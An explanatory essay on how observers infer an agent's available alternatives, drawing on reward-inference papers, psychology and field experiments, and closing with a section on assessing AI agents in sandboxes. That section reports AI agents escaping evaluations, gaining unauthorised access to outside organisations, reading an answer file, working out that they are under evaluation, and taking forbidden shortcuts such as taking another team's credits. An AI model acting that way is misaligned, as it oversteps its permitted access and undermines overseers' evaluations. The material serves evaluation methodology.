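An observer who wants to learn preferences instead of constraints has to assume a choice set, and may get it wrong. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study the effects of this error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

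Whether such a mistake matters depends partly on how the two choice sets overlap. Suppose the commuter chooses a 50-minute drive over a 70-minute bus ride. The observer wants to know whether she likes or dislikes long journeys, and uses the exponential rule above, with every ten minutes of travel adding or subtracting one unit of reward. He may not know about the bus, and he may wrongly think she could take a 35-minute train.

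| Choice set the observer assumes | What her driving suggests |
|---|---|
| Car and bus (correct) | She dislikes long journeys, by 7.4 to 1 |
| Car, bus and train | She dislikes long journeys, by 1.5 to 1 |
| Car and train | She likes long journeys, by 4.5 to 1 |

In the second row, the observer's list includes the train, which she couldn't take. The car she chose is slower than the train but faster than the bus, so her choice looks like a compromise and he learns little from it. In the third row, he has also left out the bus. The car, the fastest option she had, is now the slowest on his list, so he wrongly concludes that she prefers slower journeys.

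Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of error in simulated grids where a person demonstrates a path to a goal while avoiding lava. They measured *regret*, the reward a robot loses by acting on what it inferred from the wrong choice set instead of the right one.

| Where the best option is | How the robot's assumed set differs from the true one | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| In both sets | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
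| In both sets | Adds some false options | −0.04 |
| In both sets | Does both | −0.001 |
| Only in the robot's set | Adds some false options | 0.228 |
| Only in the robot's set | Does both | 2.059 |

The first two errors can cancel out. If the person would pick the same option from either set, swapping the two sets turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero when each mistake is as likely as its reverse. A particular mistake can still do harm, but an observer who is as likely to assume too much as too little loses nothing on average, provided that the person could choose the best option and knew it.

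The last error is the severe one. It corresponds to the observer who adds the train and forgets the bus. Its worst case had a regret of 24.7, but it did no harm in more than half of the cases. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a large choice set, because it is then less likely to leave out the poor options that make a choice look sensible.

That advice is reasonable on average, but their own peanut example is an exception. The robot included every option the person had considered and added only the cheaper bag. It still got her preferences backwards, because she had noticed only one bag and there was no worse one to compare it with. The commuter who knows of no way to travel except by car is in the same position. Freedman and colleagues also drew most of their choice sets at random, but people's blind spots aren't random. In a separate test, they simulated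 a person who considered only paths that ended at the goal, and the regret was 0.67.

If the agent does something outside the assumed choice set, the observer can tell that the set is wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot then fall back on some safe behaviour. The observer gets no such warning when the assumed set is too large.

### Inferring beliefs and planning limits along with preferences

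Another approach is to model the agent's ignorance explicitly and infer it together with her preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for an agent looking for somewhere to eat in a small town. Each hypothesis specifies how much she likes each place, what she believes about which places are open, how strongly she favours immediate rewards and how randomly she acts. The observer calculates the probability of her path under each hypothesis.

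In one example, a woman takes a long route to a vegetarian café, although a shorter one goes past a doughnut shop. A noodle shop is closed, but she may not know that. One explanation for her route is that she was going to the noodle shop, which requires that she believed it was open and liked noodles. If she knew it was closed, the observer should stay uncertain about whether she likes noodles, because her route gives no evidence either way. A model that assumes she knows everything rules out this explanation from the start.

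A second explanation is that she took the long way to avoid temptation. Evans and colleagues model an agent who divides the value of a reward by 1 + d if it is d days away. This agent takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, since 110/2 is only 55, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, since 110/32 is more than 100/31. Similarly, when she sets out, she would rather eat at the café, but she expects to give in if she walks past the doughnuts. So she avoids the short street, even though it is open, she knows about it and she would enjoy a shorter walk.

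Allowing for temptation can reverse an inference about preferences. Evans and colleagues describe an agent who eats doughnuts two times out of three and goes to the café the other time. Their model gives a 0.59 probability that she prefers the café, while a model without temptation implies that she prefers doughnuts. The 0.59 figure is weak support, and it depends on how much random behaviour the observer expected beforehand.

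They also asked 120 people to explain similar paths, and these people rated explanations involving temptation highest. This shows that the model's inferences are somewhat like people's. The ratings can't show that people's explanations are correct, because no real diner with real preferences took those paths.

An agent may also know the map but fail to work out a route. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes someone in a maze who goes to an orange star instead of a blue one when both are easy to find. When the orange star is just as far away but the way to it is harder to work out, she goes to the blue one. A limit on how many moves ahead she can search explains the change. The usual model, which adds random errors to good decisions, can't explain it, because the value of reaching each star hasn't changed.

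Jacob and colleagues infer this limit together with the agent's goals. In a test with simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead, they recovered the limits almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next moves, against 20 per cent for the random-error model. This test was easy because the simulated agents searched exactly as the model assumed. The method also matched or outperformed the random-error model on human data from a language game and from chess, where the inferred limits were related to the players' skill.

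An observer can recognise a search limit when the agent takes an alternative if it is easy to work out but misses it if it is hard, even though it is worth the same in both cases. Neither a wall nor a dislike of the destination would produce that pattern. An agent with a search limit might need only a hint about the first turning.

### Learning from how others adapt

So far the observer has watched only the agent whose alternatives he wants to infer. The people and machines around her may have more information about her limits than he does, and may adjust their behaviour to those limits.

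*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to pairs of robots carrying a long object. One robot has a hidden fault, such as a joint that can't turn past a certain angle. If the robot never bends that joint, the joint may be stuck, or the task may not have required it to bend. The robot's partner may also compensate so well that the object moves exactly as it would without the fault. This compensation hides the fault unless the observer watches both robots, in which case it reveals the fault.

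Ye and colleagues list the possible faults, between 172 and 2,665 depending on the setting, and predict how both robots would move under each. The fault whose predictions best match both robots' observed movements becomes the most probable. In the hardest of their three simulated settings, where each robot is an arm on a moving base, the error after eight demonstrations was 0.009 (0 is perfect), compared with 0.042 when they used only the faulty robot's movements. In the simplest setting, the partner's movements helped with only one or two demonstrations but made no real difference after that.

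They then let a new robot take the partner's place on a task with obstacles. The new robot succeeded in 63 per cent of attempts in the hardest setting, compared with 70 per cent when the researchers told it what the fault was and 26 per cent when it had no information about the fault. A robot that only copied the demonstrations never succeeded, because the new task required movements it hadn't seen.

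These results come from simulations in which the observer knew the robots' goals, how they chose their actions and the full list of possible faults. The method also assumes that the partner responds to the actual fault. Suppose the commuter's colleagues move their weekly meeting from 8.30 to 9.15. This suggests that she can't get to work earlier, which her arrival times wouldn't show if she has always come in just before the meeting. But her colleagues may wrongly believe, without having asked her, that no early train runs. The new meeting time is then evidence of their belief, and an observer who treats it as evidence about the railway will repeat their mistake.

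## Testing the explanation by changing the situation

The colleagues who moved the meeting never checked their impression of why the commuter arrives when she does. They could have asked her to come in at 8.30 once and seen what happened. An observer who can change the situation doesn't have to wait for a bus strike to get a useful comparison. He also has good reason to distrust his impressions, because people allow too little for constraints even after being told about them.

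### What observers make of constrained behaviour

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba and asked what its author really thought. The essay, supposedly an answer from a political science exam, either defended Castro or criticised him. Some students saw an exam question that let the author pick a side, and others saw one that told him which side to take. They estimated his attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour):

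| Who picked the side | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| The instructor | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

If authors always write what the question demands, an admirer of Castro and a critic are equally likely to produce the assigned essay. The essay is then no evidence of who wrote it, and the gap in the second row should be close to zero. The students allowed for the assignment, but only enough to halve the gap. An admirer might write a better defence than a critic would, but these essays were mediocre and used familiar arguments, so their quality revealed little about the author's view.

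The students disagreed most about the assigned pro-Castro essay. Their estimates had a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with 4 or less for the other essays. Jones and Harris thought some students had relied on the essay and others had almost ignored it. They also worried that students had missed the instruction or doubted the story about the exam. So in a second experiment, they presented the essay as a speech for a college debate and had some students write an assigned speech themselves first. They found the same tendency in all three experiments, and psychologists now call it correspondence bias. According to Carleton College's *Possible Explanations*, researchers using this design replicated it for more than 30 years and with other topics.

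Children seem to do better in some studies. When a child in a story takes the only toy within reach, young children usually decline to say that she prefers it. To test how far this ability extends, Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2022), in *The Role of Alternatives in Children's Reasoning about Constrained Choices*, told 133 children aged 5 to 12 about three girls who each had to pick a toy at school. Some children heard that the first two girls could reach both toys, while others heard that they could not. The third girl, Cody, was too small to reach the triangle toy on the high shelf and took the circle toy from the low one. The researchers then asked whether Cody liked the circle more.

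Children who had heard about the girls with a free choice were more likely to refuse to infer a preference, particularly the older children. Their odds of mentioning the constraint when explaining their answer were about four times as high. Nearly all the children could say which shelf the girls could reach, so they knew about the constraint but didn't always use it. When Amemiya and colleagues tried a version in which the shelf held only one toy, the earlier stories had less effect on whether children inferred a preference. Some children who thought Cody preferred the circle said she could have asked the teacher for help, which could have got her a toy from a high shelf but not one that wasn't there.

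An observer of the commuter is like the children who heard only about constrained girls. The timetable has been the same for as long as he has watched her, so nothing draws his attention to it until it changes.

Adults can also take account of what an agent knows. Kirfel, Mandelkern and Phillips, in *Representations of what's possible reflect others' epistemic states*, described a hiker, Brad, who is lost in the Canadian wilderness five miles from a town, which he knows about in only one of two versions of the story. Across 16 stories of this kind, the agent's knowledge changed which actions people saw as available to him, and this affected whether they thought he "had to" do what he did. But Kirfel and colleagues told participants what Brad knew, which someone watching a real hiker would have to find out.

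### Four changes and what they predict

An observer can remove whatever he thinks is blocking the alternative, tell the agent about it, make it more valuable, or make her try it. These predictions hold if only one cause is at work, and if an agent who is constrained, unaware or inattentive would otherwise take the alternative:

| Change | Constraint | Unawareness | Inattention | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
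| Remove the suspected block | She takes the alternative | No change, unless the removal makes news | No change, unless the removal reminds her | No change |
| Tell her about the alternative | No change, or a failed attempt | She takes it and keeps taking it | She takes it, but may lapse when the reminders stop | No change |
| Make the alternative more valuable | No change | No change, unless she hears of it | No change, unless the gain catches her attention | She takes it once the gain outweighs her dislike |
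| Make her try it | She cannot comply | She complies and may carry on | She complies, but may drift back | She complies, then stops when she is free to |

A change in behaviour is usually more informative than no change. If the commuter ignores a leaflet about the train, she may be unable to catch it or may dislike it. The observer can then offer her £20 for each train journey. If she takes the train and collects the money, she can catch it. If she refuses, both explanations remain possible, so he should also arrange an earlier train and repeat the offer. He should check that each change happened, because if the earlier train never ran, he could wrongly conclude that the departure time wasn't what stopped her.

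He also needs a comparison, because the commuter's ageing car might have led her to try the train this month anyway. Researchers change the situation for some people and not for others, preferably at random, and compare the two groups. They learn how common each explanation is in the group, which may be all a council wants to know.

### Removing a block: housing vouchers

Many low-income families in the United States receive vouchers that help pay their rent. They could use these in neighbourhoods where poor children tend to earn more as adults, but most live elsewhere. They may prefer to stay near relatives and work, or something may be keeping them out. *Creating Moves to Opportunity* (Bergman, Chetty and colleagues, 2024) tested these explanations with about 430 families in Seattle and the surrounding county.

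All the families had vouchers they could use anywhere. A randomly chosen group also received help moving to a high-opportunity area. Staff helped them search and approached landlords for them, and the programme paid some of the costs of moving, such as deposits. Of the families who received this help, 53 per cent moved to a high-opportunity area, compared with 15 per cent of those who did not.

If most families had not wanted to live in these neighbourhoods, so many would not have moved there when given help finding a flat. Those who moved also tended to stay when their leases came up for renewal, which makes it less likely that the staff had talked them into moving. It is less clear why the other 47 per cent didn't move there. Some may have preferred to live elsewhere, and others may have faced an obstacle that the staff couldn't remove.

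The result also doesn't show which obstacle mattered, since the families received information, money and personal help together. Bergman and colleagues therefore ran a second phase that gave some families only information and money, some a reduced form of personal help as well, and some the whole package. The whole package had about five times as much effect as information and money alone, and about three times as much as the reduced help. Most families therefore needed more than information and money. The personal help may have persuaded landlords to accept the families, which would remove a constraint, or it may have kept tired parents searching when they would otherwise have given up.

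### Telling the agent: letters to students

American students with excellent test scores and low family incomes often don't apply to selective colleges, although many of these colleges would admit them and charge them less than a local college would. Caroline Hoxby and Sarah Turner sent a random selection of these students a package containing application advice, estimates of what different colleges would really cost a family like theirs, and application fee waivers (*Expanding College Opportunities for High-Achieving, Low Income Students*, 2013). The package cost about $6 per student. The share of students who enrolled at a college matching their academic record rose by about 5 percentage points.

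This suggests that some students had not known what was open to them. But besides supplying information, the package waived application fees, which were a small financial barrier. Students who could afford one fee but not five would have responded to the waivers alone.

*A National-Level Informational Experiment to Promote Enrollment in Selective Colleges* (Gurantz, Howell and colleagues, 2021) reports on a much larger campaign by the College Board, which runs the SAT. The campaign reached 785,000 low- and middle-income students but made no overall difference to where they enrolled. These students had test scores in the top half, whereas Hoxby and Turner had concentrated on roughly the top tenth, so a smaller share of the College Board's students could gain from applying to a very selective college. By then, some may also have found the same information online. The result shows that unawareness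 in one group is weak evidence of unawareness in another, though it doesn't show that Hoxby and Turner were wrong about their students.

A third experiment suggests a different obstacle. In *Closing the Gap*, Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues (2021) tested a personal letter from the University of Michigan promising high-achieving, low-income students in the state four years of free tuition if the university admitted them. The offer added no money, because such students could already expect grants that covered their tuition. Even so, 68 per cent of the students who received the letter applied and 27 per cent enrolled, compared with 26 per cent and 12 per cent of those who did not receive it.

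Nearly every strong student in Michigan almost certainly knew of the University of Michigan. Most were probably unsure what it would cost them, since students normally learned how much aid they would get only after applying. A letter addressed to them may also have made them think about the university or feel that it wanted them. An ordinary brochure might tell students that a university exists without settling the price, making them think about going there, or making them feel wanted.

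### Making the alternative more valuable: loans to firms

Any firm would like to replace an expensive loan with a cheap one, so a firm's accepting a cheap loan from a bank doesn't show that it was short of credit. To test whether firms are short of credit, *Do Firms Want to Borrow More?* (Banerjee and Duflo, 2014) looks at what they do with the money.

Imagine a firm that has borrowed 100 from a bank at 15 per cent and 50 from other lenders at 25 per cent. The bank offers it another 30 at 15 per cent.

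1. If the firm could already borrow as much as it liked at 25 per cent, it had expanded until further investment would earn no more than 25 per cent.
2. It still owes money at 25 per cent after accepting the bank's offer, so an extra unit of investment still costs it 25 per cent.
3. It therefore uses the 30 to repay expensive debt. Its total borrowing remains 150, and its sales don't change.
4. If the other lenders had refused to lend it more than 50, it may have had better investments that it couldn't pay for. It then invests the 30, and its sales grow.

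Banerjee and Duflo applied this reasoning to a rule that made Indian banks reserve part of their lending for small firms. In 1998, the government raised the size limit for these firms from 6.5 million to 30 million rupees of investment in plant and machinery. It lowered the limit to 10 million in 2000. Firms between the 6.5 million and 30 million limits gained access to the reserved credit in 1998, and many lost it in 2000, while smaller firms were eligible throughout.

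After 1998, the newly eligible firms borrowed more, and their sales and profits grew faster than those of the smaller firms. When the government reversed the rule, this advantage went away. Banerjee and Duflo found no sign that firms had merely swapped expensive loans for cheap ones, and concluded that many had been severely short of credit.

The firms weren't randomly assigned, so medium-sized firms might have done better in 1998 for other reasons. The reversal makes that less likely, because those reasons would have had to appear in 1998 and fade in 2000. An observer can apply the same idea to a single person. If the council gives the commuter £20 a week, money was probably the obstacle if she spends it on the train fare, but probably not if she spends it on petrol.

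### Making the agent try it: the Tube strike

In February 2014, a 48-hour strike on the London Underground closed 171 of its 270 stations for at least part of the time. Many commuters had to find another way to work until the stations reopened. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) used electronic travel card records to see whether these commuters then went back to their old routes.

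They selected 18,113 people who had travelled on every ordinary weekday morning in the four-week sample and on at least one strike day. They identified each person's usual entry and exit stations, then compared people who had deviated from this journey during the strike with people who had not. After the strike, use of the usual journey fell by 5.7 percentage points more among those who had deviated. Among 6,946 people who had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before the strike, the share who had switched by the end of the sample was about 5.4 percentage points higher for those who had deviated during the strike than for those who had not.

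The new route must have been available to most of these switchers before the strike. They hadn't firmly rejected it either, since they kept using it once they could return to their old one. That leaves ignorance, uncertainty and habit as possible explanations. Larcom and colleagues found evidence of ignorance by using the Underground map, which distorts distances more in some areas than others. People from the more distorted areas were generally more likely to change their journeys after having to experiment. There was also some sign that people on slower lines were more likely to change.

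The size of the effect is less certain. People who changed route during the strike may change routes more easily than others, and the comparison corrects only for differences between people that stay fixed over time. Larcom and colleagues also compared people whose usual entry or exit station closed with people whose stations stayed open. Station closures depended less on the traveller's character, but this comparison found a difference of only 0.9 points. They consider this an underestimate, because some people whose stations stayed open still had to change route when a connecting station closed. The true figure could lie between the two estimates. The records also end about a week after the strike, so they can't show whether people later returned to their old routes.

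Could these travellers have known that better routes might exist but found it too much trouble to look? A rational traveller should try a new route if

c < E[max(x − z, 0)]

Here c is the cost of trying the new route, z is the value of her present route and x is the unknown value of the new one. The right-hand side is the average gain, counting a worse route as zero because she can return to her old one. People who had to experiment saved about 20 seconds per journey on average, including those who found nothing better. Larcom and colleagues estimate that saving 40 seconds a day for four years is worth about £380. Not looking would have been justified only if a day's experiment cost more than that, which they find implausible.

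The calculation assumes that travellers had accurate beliefs about how much they might gain. Someone who doesn't suspect there is a better route, or thinks it very unlikely, has no reason to look. The £380 is therefore evidence against the idea that well-informed travellers didn't search because it was too much trouble. It doesn't show whether the rest were unaware of other routes or had considered them and guessed wrong.

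### Animals that did not escape

An agent sometimes does nothing even though it could take an alternative and has good reason to. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier (1967) studied 24 dogs in three groups of eight. Dogs in the first group received electric shocks that they could stop by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group received shocks of the same length as a dog in the first, but could not stop them. The third group received no shocks at this stage.

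A day later, the researchers put each dog in a box divided by a low barrier. The dog could end a shock by jumping over the barrier. Six of the eight dogs that had been unable to control the earlier shocks failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials. None of the dogs that had controlled the shocks failed this often, and only one of the dogs with no earlier shocks did.

Similar dogs in the comparison groups jumped the barrier, so it is unlikely that the passive dogs couldn't get over it or didn't much mind the shock. An observer who saw only a passive dog might have accepted either explanation. Seligman and Maier proposed that the passive dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference and expected the same in the new box, a condition they called *learned helplessness*. In the terms used for the commuter, escaping was feasible, but the dog didn't believe it was.

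If that explanation is right, making a dog cross the barrier should show it that crossing works. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) repeatedly dragged passive dogs across the box, and the dogs began to escape by themselves. This matches the prediction for an agent that is made to try an action.

It also fits a different explanation, which Maier and Seligman came to prefer. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), they concluded that their original theory had reversed what is learned and what is unlearned: passivity is an animal's unlearned response to prolonged shock, but the animal can learn that it has control. Activity in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a region of the brainstem, produces the passivity. When the animal detects control, part of its prefrontal cortex inhibits this response, which protects the animal later. On this account, dragging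 the dogs worked because it gave them an experience of control they had lacked, whereas the original theory held that it corrected a mistaken belief.

Both explanations predict that dragging will help, so repeating that test could not distinguish between them. Researchers distinguished between them by changing activity in the prefrontal cortex of rats. When they switched off the relevant part while rats were able to stop a shock, the rats later behaved like helpless ones. Activating the same part in rats that could not stop the shock protected them from becoming helpless.

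The revised account doesn't fit neatly into any of the table's four columns. The dogs had a clear path and strong enough legs, so the world didn't constrain them. But if the brainstem response suppressed their attempts to escape, they resemble Alarice, the pianist who would play *Chopsticks* perfectly if she could bring herself to try. An observer would be wrong to say they had considered escape and rejected it.

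### Did the leaflet inform her or remind her?

Information directs people's attention even when they already know what it says, so a commuter who takes the train after reading a leaflet did not necessarily learn anything from it.

Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, had 590 people each choose 80 times between two ways of earning a bonus. Option A offered a guaranteed sum plus a lottery, and option B paid the value of several coins and coloured boxes. Three-quarters of the participants knew exactly what every coin and colour was worth. Conlon still showed some people messages such as "Remember, 12 pennies add $0.12!", after explaining that he picked each message's subject at random. Their choices became 69 per cent more responsive to whatever the message described, and about 10 per cent less responsive to everything else.

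In the final round, some participants learned that option A's lottery paid out about 10 per cent of the time, less than the 27 per cent they had estimated on average. The share who chose option A still rose by 5.1 percentage points. A message that mentioned the lottery without giving the odds raised the share by 9.1 points. Drawing attention to the lottery therefore made option A more popular, and learning the odds removed only about four points of the gain.

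A successful leaflet therefore doesn't prove that commuters were unaware of the train. The council could ask a separate random sample of residents to name every way of getting to work, and then ask whether they have heard of the line. People who recognise it but didn't name it have probably forgotten it. Using a separate sample keeps the questions from reminding anyone in the leaflet experiment about the train. The council could also stop sending leaflets and keep counting passengers, since commuters who tend to forget the train are more likely to stop taking it. With enough money and patience, it could add a test with bets, like the one using parking permits described earlier.

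Attention also distorts tests of what people value. Suppose the council wants to know whether commuters care more about the fare or the journey time. In Conlon's model, when people have accurate beliefs about two attributes k and j,

response to k / response to j = (vₖ / vⱼ) × (θₖ / θⱼ)

Each v is how much people value an attribute, and each θ is how much attention they pay to it, from 0 to 1. Suppose they value a pound off the fare as much as a certain number of minutes saved. If a leaflet about times raises their attention to time to 0.8 while their attention to fares is 0.4, those minutes will seem to matter twice as much as the pound. A leaflet about fares could make the pound seem to matter twice as much as the minutes.

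Many researchers try to avoid the problem by giving everyone information about the same attribute but varying the content. For example, one group might read in a leaflet that the train took 34 minutes on average last month, and another that it took 37 minutes on average last year, both true. The two leaflets draw about the same attention to time, so the difference between the groups reflects the figures. But people still pay more attention to time than to anything the leaflets left out. When Conlon analysed his data this way, people appeared to value the boxes at 31 per cent of the coins' value if the messages were about a coin and 147 per cent if they were about a box, whereas the correct figure was 100 per cent.

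He solves this by running two such experiments side by side, one varying the information about times and the other the information about fares, and comparing how strongly people respond to each. The attention terms cancel if each leaflet draws equal attention to its own subject. In his experiment, this method came within 11 per cent of the correct answer. The leaflets might not draw equal attention outside the laboratory, where a fare is a single familiar number and a journey time may need some thought.

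### Programmes that change several things at once

The housing programme and the college letters both combined several kinds of help. Testing each part separately is an obvious remedy, but it can mislead if people face more than one obstacle. Suppose the council randomly divides commuters into four groups, gives some a leaflet and some an earlier train, and finds these shares taking the train:

| | No leaflet | Leaflet |
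|---|---|---|
| Present timetable | 2% | 3% |
| Earlier first train | 3% | 25% |

Each change on its own adds one percentage point. Many commuters needed both, because they had never heard of the line and couldn't have used it even if they had. A council that tested the changes only separately would have wrongly concluded that commuters dislike trains. To find out which parts of a programme matter, researchers have to test the parts alone and together. With two parts this takes four groups, but with five it takes 32, so they usually test only the combinations they think most likely to matter.

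### When the agent responds to the test

A commuter who knows that the council is counting passengers may take the train to be helpful, then go back to her car when the study ends. Or, if she expects the council to raise its offer, she might refuse £5 to take the train even though £5 would be enough to persuade her. The observer would then wrongly conclude that she strongly dislikes the train.

The Tube strike avoided most of this problem. The union called it over ticket offices and redundancies, and the researchers studied existing travel records, so nobody changed route to please them. An observer who has to run his own test can send the comparison group an equally friendly letter about something else, such as recycling. If both groups then take the train more often, the contact itself may be the cause. He can also measure the outcome from ticket sales instead of asking people, and keep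 measuring after the study appears to be over. To discourage bargaining, he can set the reward at random, make clear that he will offer it only once, and compare people who received different amounts.

These precautions are harder to take with one person, because the observer has no second group and can't erase what she has learned, so the order of the tests matters. He should begin with changes that tell her as little as possible, such as running an earlier train for a month without publicity. If she takes it, she already knew about the line and was waiting for a better time. Next he could give her half an hour to compare her routes without any new facts, then the leaflet, and then a reward. He should make her try the train last. If he began by buying her a ticket and walking her to the platform, she might take the train every day afterwards, but he could no longer find out whether she had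 forgotten it, never heard of it or expected to dislike it.

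## Assessing a sandbox and the behaviour seen inside it

AI agents are easier to test than people, who can encounter a situation for the first time only once. An observer can start a fresh copy of the agent for every run and repeat the same situation hundreds of times, changing one thing at a time. Developers and government institutes usually do this in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach or affect. These limits make the test safe, but they may also be the reason the agent behaves well.

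Suppose a company asks an agent to estimate last quarter's sales from older data. The finance department keeps the real figures in a folder the agent is not supposed to open, and in 300 runs the agent never opens it. The company wants to conclude that the agent respects other people's files. Whether the runs support that conclusion depends on what the sandbox did to the folder.

### What a sandbox does to an alternative

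| What the designers do | The finance folder | What 300 clean runs show |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the alternative | The folder isn't on the machine | Nothing, unless the agent thought it was there |
| Hide it | The folder is there, but nothing mentions it | The agent didn't find it, or found it and left it alone |
| Simulate its consequences | The folder holds invented figures | The agent leaves such folders alone, if it took this one for real |
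| Leave it open but forbid it | The agent can read the folder, but its instructions say not to | The agent obeyed, if it noticed the folder and understood the rule |

If the designers removed the folder, only the agent's attempts to reach it are informative, as with the commuter who walked to the station for a cancelled train. An agent that searches the disk for the real figures gives some evidence of what it would do if they were there. If the designers hid the folder, the observer can check the command log to see whether the agent ever found it.

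Simulation lets the agent carry out an act without hurting anyone. But if the agent realises that the figures in the folder are invented, whether it opens the folder shows little about how it would treat real figures.

When an agent leaves alone a forbidden folder that it could open, this is the best evidence of rejection, provided the agent had something to gain by opening it. Even then, the setting can be misleading. Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh (2026), in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, describe a guessing game in which the program's code showed where to find the answer. Some models read the answer file. A model might take the file for part of the puzzle, since no competent tester would leave the answer there by accident.

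A single sandbox can handle each alternative differently. It might remove the agent's access to the company's payroll, simulate its email, and forbid it from using the finance folder while leaving the folder accessible. A claim that the agent "behaved well in the sandbox" is therefore incomplete without specifying which alternative is meant.

### Checking what was possible

The designers and the agent may each be wrong, in different ways, about what the sandbox allows. The observer needs to know what the designers think the agent can do, what it can actually do, and what it believes it can do.

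The designers' view is easiest to establish if they write it down before the first run, because afterwards they may persuade themselves that they expected whatever happened.

Someone other than the designers should test what the sandbox allows by trying each act from inside it with the agent's permissions, including acts the designers think they have ruled out. Barriers failed in several evaluations in 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), from the trade publication Help Net Security, mentions agents that broke out of an internal OpenAI evaluation. It also mentions a test environment left connected to the open internet by mistake, from which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

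A smaller error can also change what a result means. In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, asked several models to take over a simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, but a configuration error had given them a better starting position than planned. The result therefore applies to an easier problem than AISI intended.

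The agent's beliefs are harder to check. The observer can read what it wrote while working and look for failed attempts. He can also copy the agent partway through a run and question the copy, so that the question doesn't influence the original. Asking a model in general terms whether it would open a forbidden folder is a poor substitute. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, point out that such questions give a model a short description and a few answers to pick from, whereas an agent doing a task has to work out its situation from files, messages and the results of its own actions, and can respond in many more ways. They concede that the evidence is still preliminary.

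An agent may also know more than the designers intended. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox with almost no network access and told it to find out how and why it was there. It identified AISI by name, worked out the full name of the employee running it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. It also concluded that it was in an evaluation.

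This shows what an agent can discover when told to look. An agent estimating sales figures might never look, but its designers can't assume it doesn't know something just because they didn't tell it.

### The chance of seeing a forbidden act

Let p be the chance that the forbidden act is possible in a given run, n the chance that the agent notices it if it is possible, and a the chance that the agent then does it. If the log records every such act, the chance of seeing one in a run is

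q = p × n × a

The last factor, a, is the agent's *propensity*, which is how often it takes an action it can take and knows about. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young contrast propensity with *capability*. A model is capable of something if it would usually succeed at it when trying, which is close to the account of feasibility as success given trying. A model may be capable of explaining how to make a weapon but have no tendency to do so.

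The company saw no forbidden act in 300 runs. The largest value of q that would still produce such a clean record 5 per cent of the time satisfies

(1 − q)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives q ≈ 0.01. With 95 per cent confidence, then, the agent opens the folder in at most about 1 per cent of runs like these. This limits the product of the three factors, and what it implies about propensity depends on the other two. If the folder was readable in every run:

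| How often the agent notices the folder | Highest propensity consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| Every run | 1% |
| 20% of runs | 5% |
| 2% of runs | 50% |
| Fewer than 1% of runs | No limit |

An agent that notices the folder in only 2 per cent of runs could therefore open it half the time it notices and still never open it in the observed runs. If the logs show when the agent noticed the folder, the observer can estimate its propensity to open the folder once noticed. If it noticed in six runs and never opened the folder, that propensity is at most about 39 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 runs in which the agent noticed the folder, or 15,000 runs altogether. The observer could instead mention the folder in the instructions, but this may give the agent an idea it would not otherwise have had.

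The factor p needs to be treated separately because it usually doesn't vary from run to run. If a wrong setting made the folder unreadable, it was probably unreadable in all 300 runs. More runs with the same setting can't reveal the mistake, but a tester can find it by trying to read the folder once.

The 1 per cent limit also applies only to runs like those in the test. Suppose the company moves the agent to the finance department, where it comes across the folder in half its runs. If its propensity is 50 per cent, it will open the folder in 25 per cent of all its runs there, although the agent itself hasn't changed.

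### A permitted route and a prohibited shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a useful shortcut. In one task, a team's budget is about to run out, which will slow its online service. The agent can reduce the service's costs and request more money, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each model did eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

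The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, and three of the seven tasks for 73. The rates in different versions of the tasks are more informative than the average:

| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route works | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, success described as critical | 4 |
| Rule against the shortcut is vague | 14 |
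| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

Comparing the two versions that permit the shortcut suggests that the models took it because it was useful. It also suggests that a fair test needs a useful shortcut, since an agent gives up nothing by ignoring a useless one.

The headline figure includes 18 runs in which the shortcut was permitted, so the models in those runs broke no rule. Without the versions that permitted the shortcut and the one with the vague rule, there were 54 shortcuts in 1,050 runs, which is also 5.1 per cent. Most of the 54 came from the version with the blocked route.

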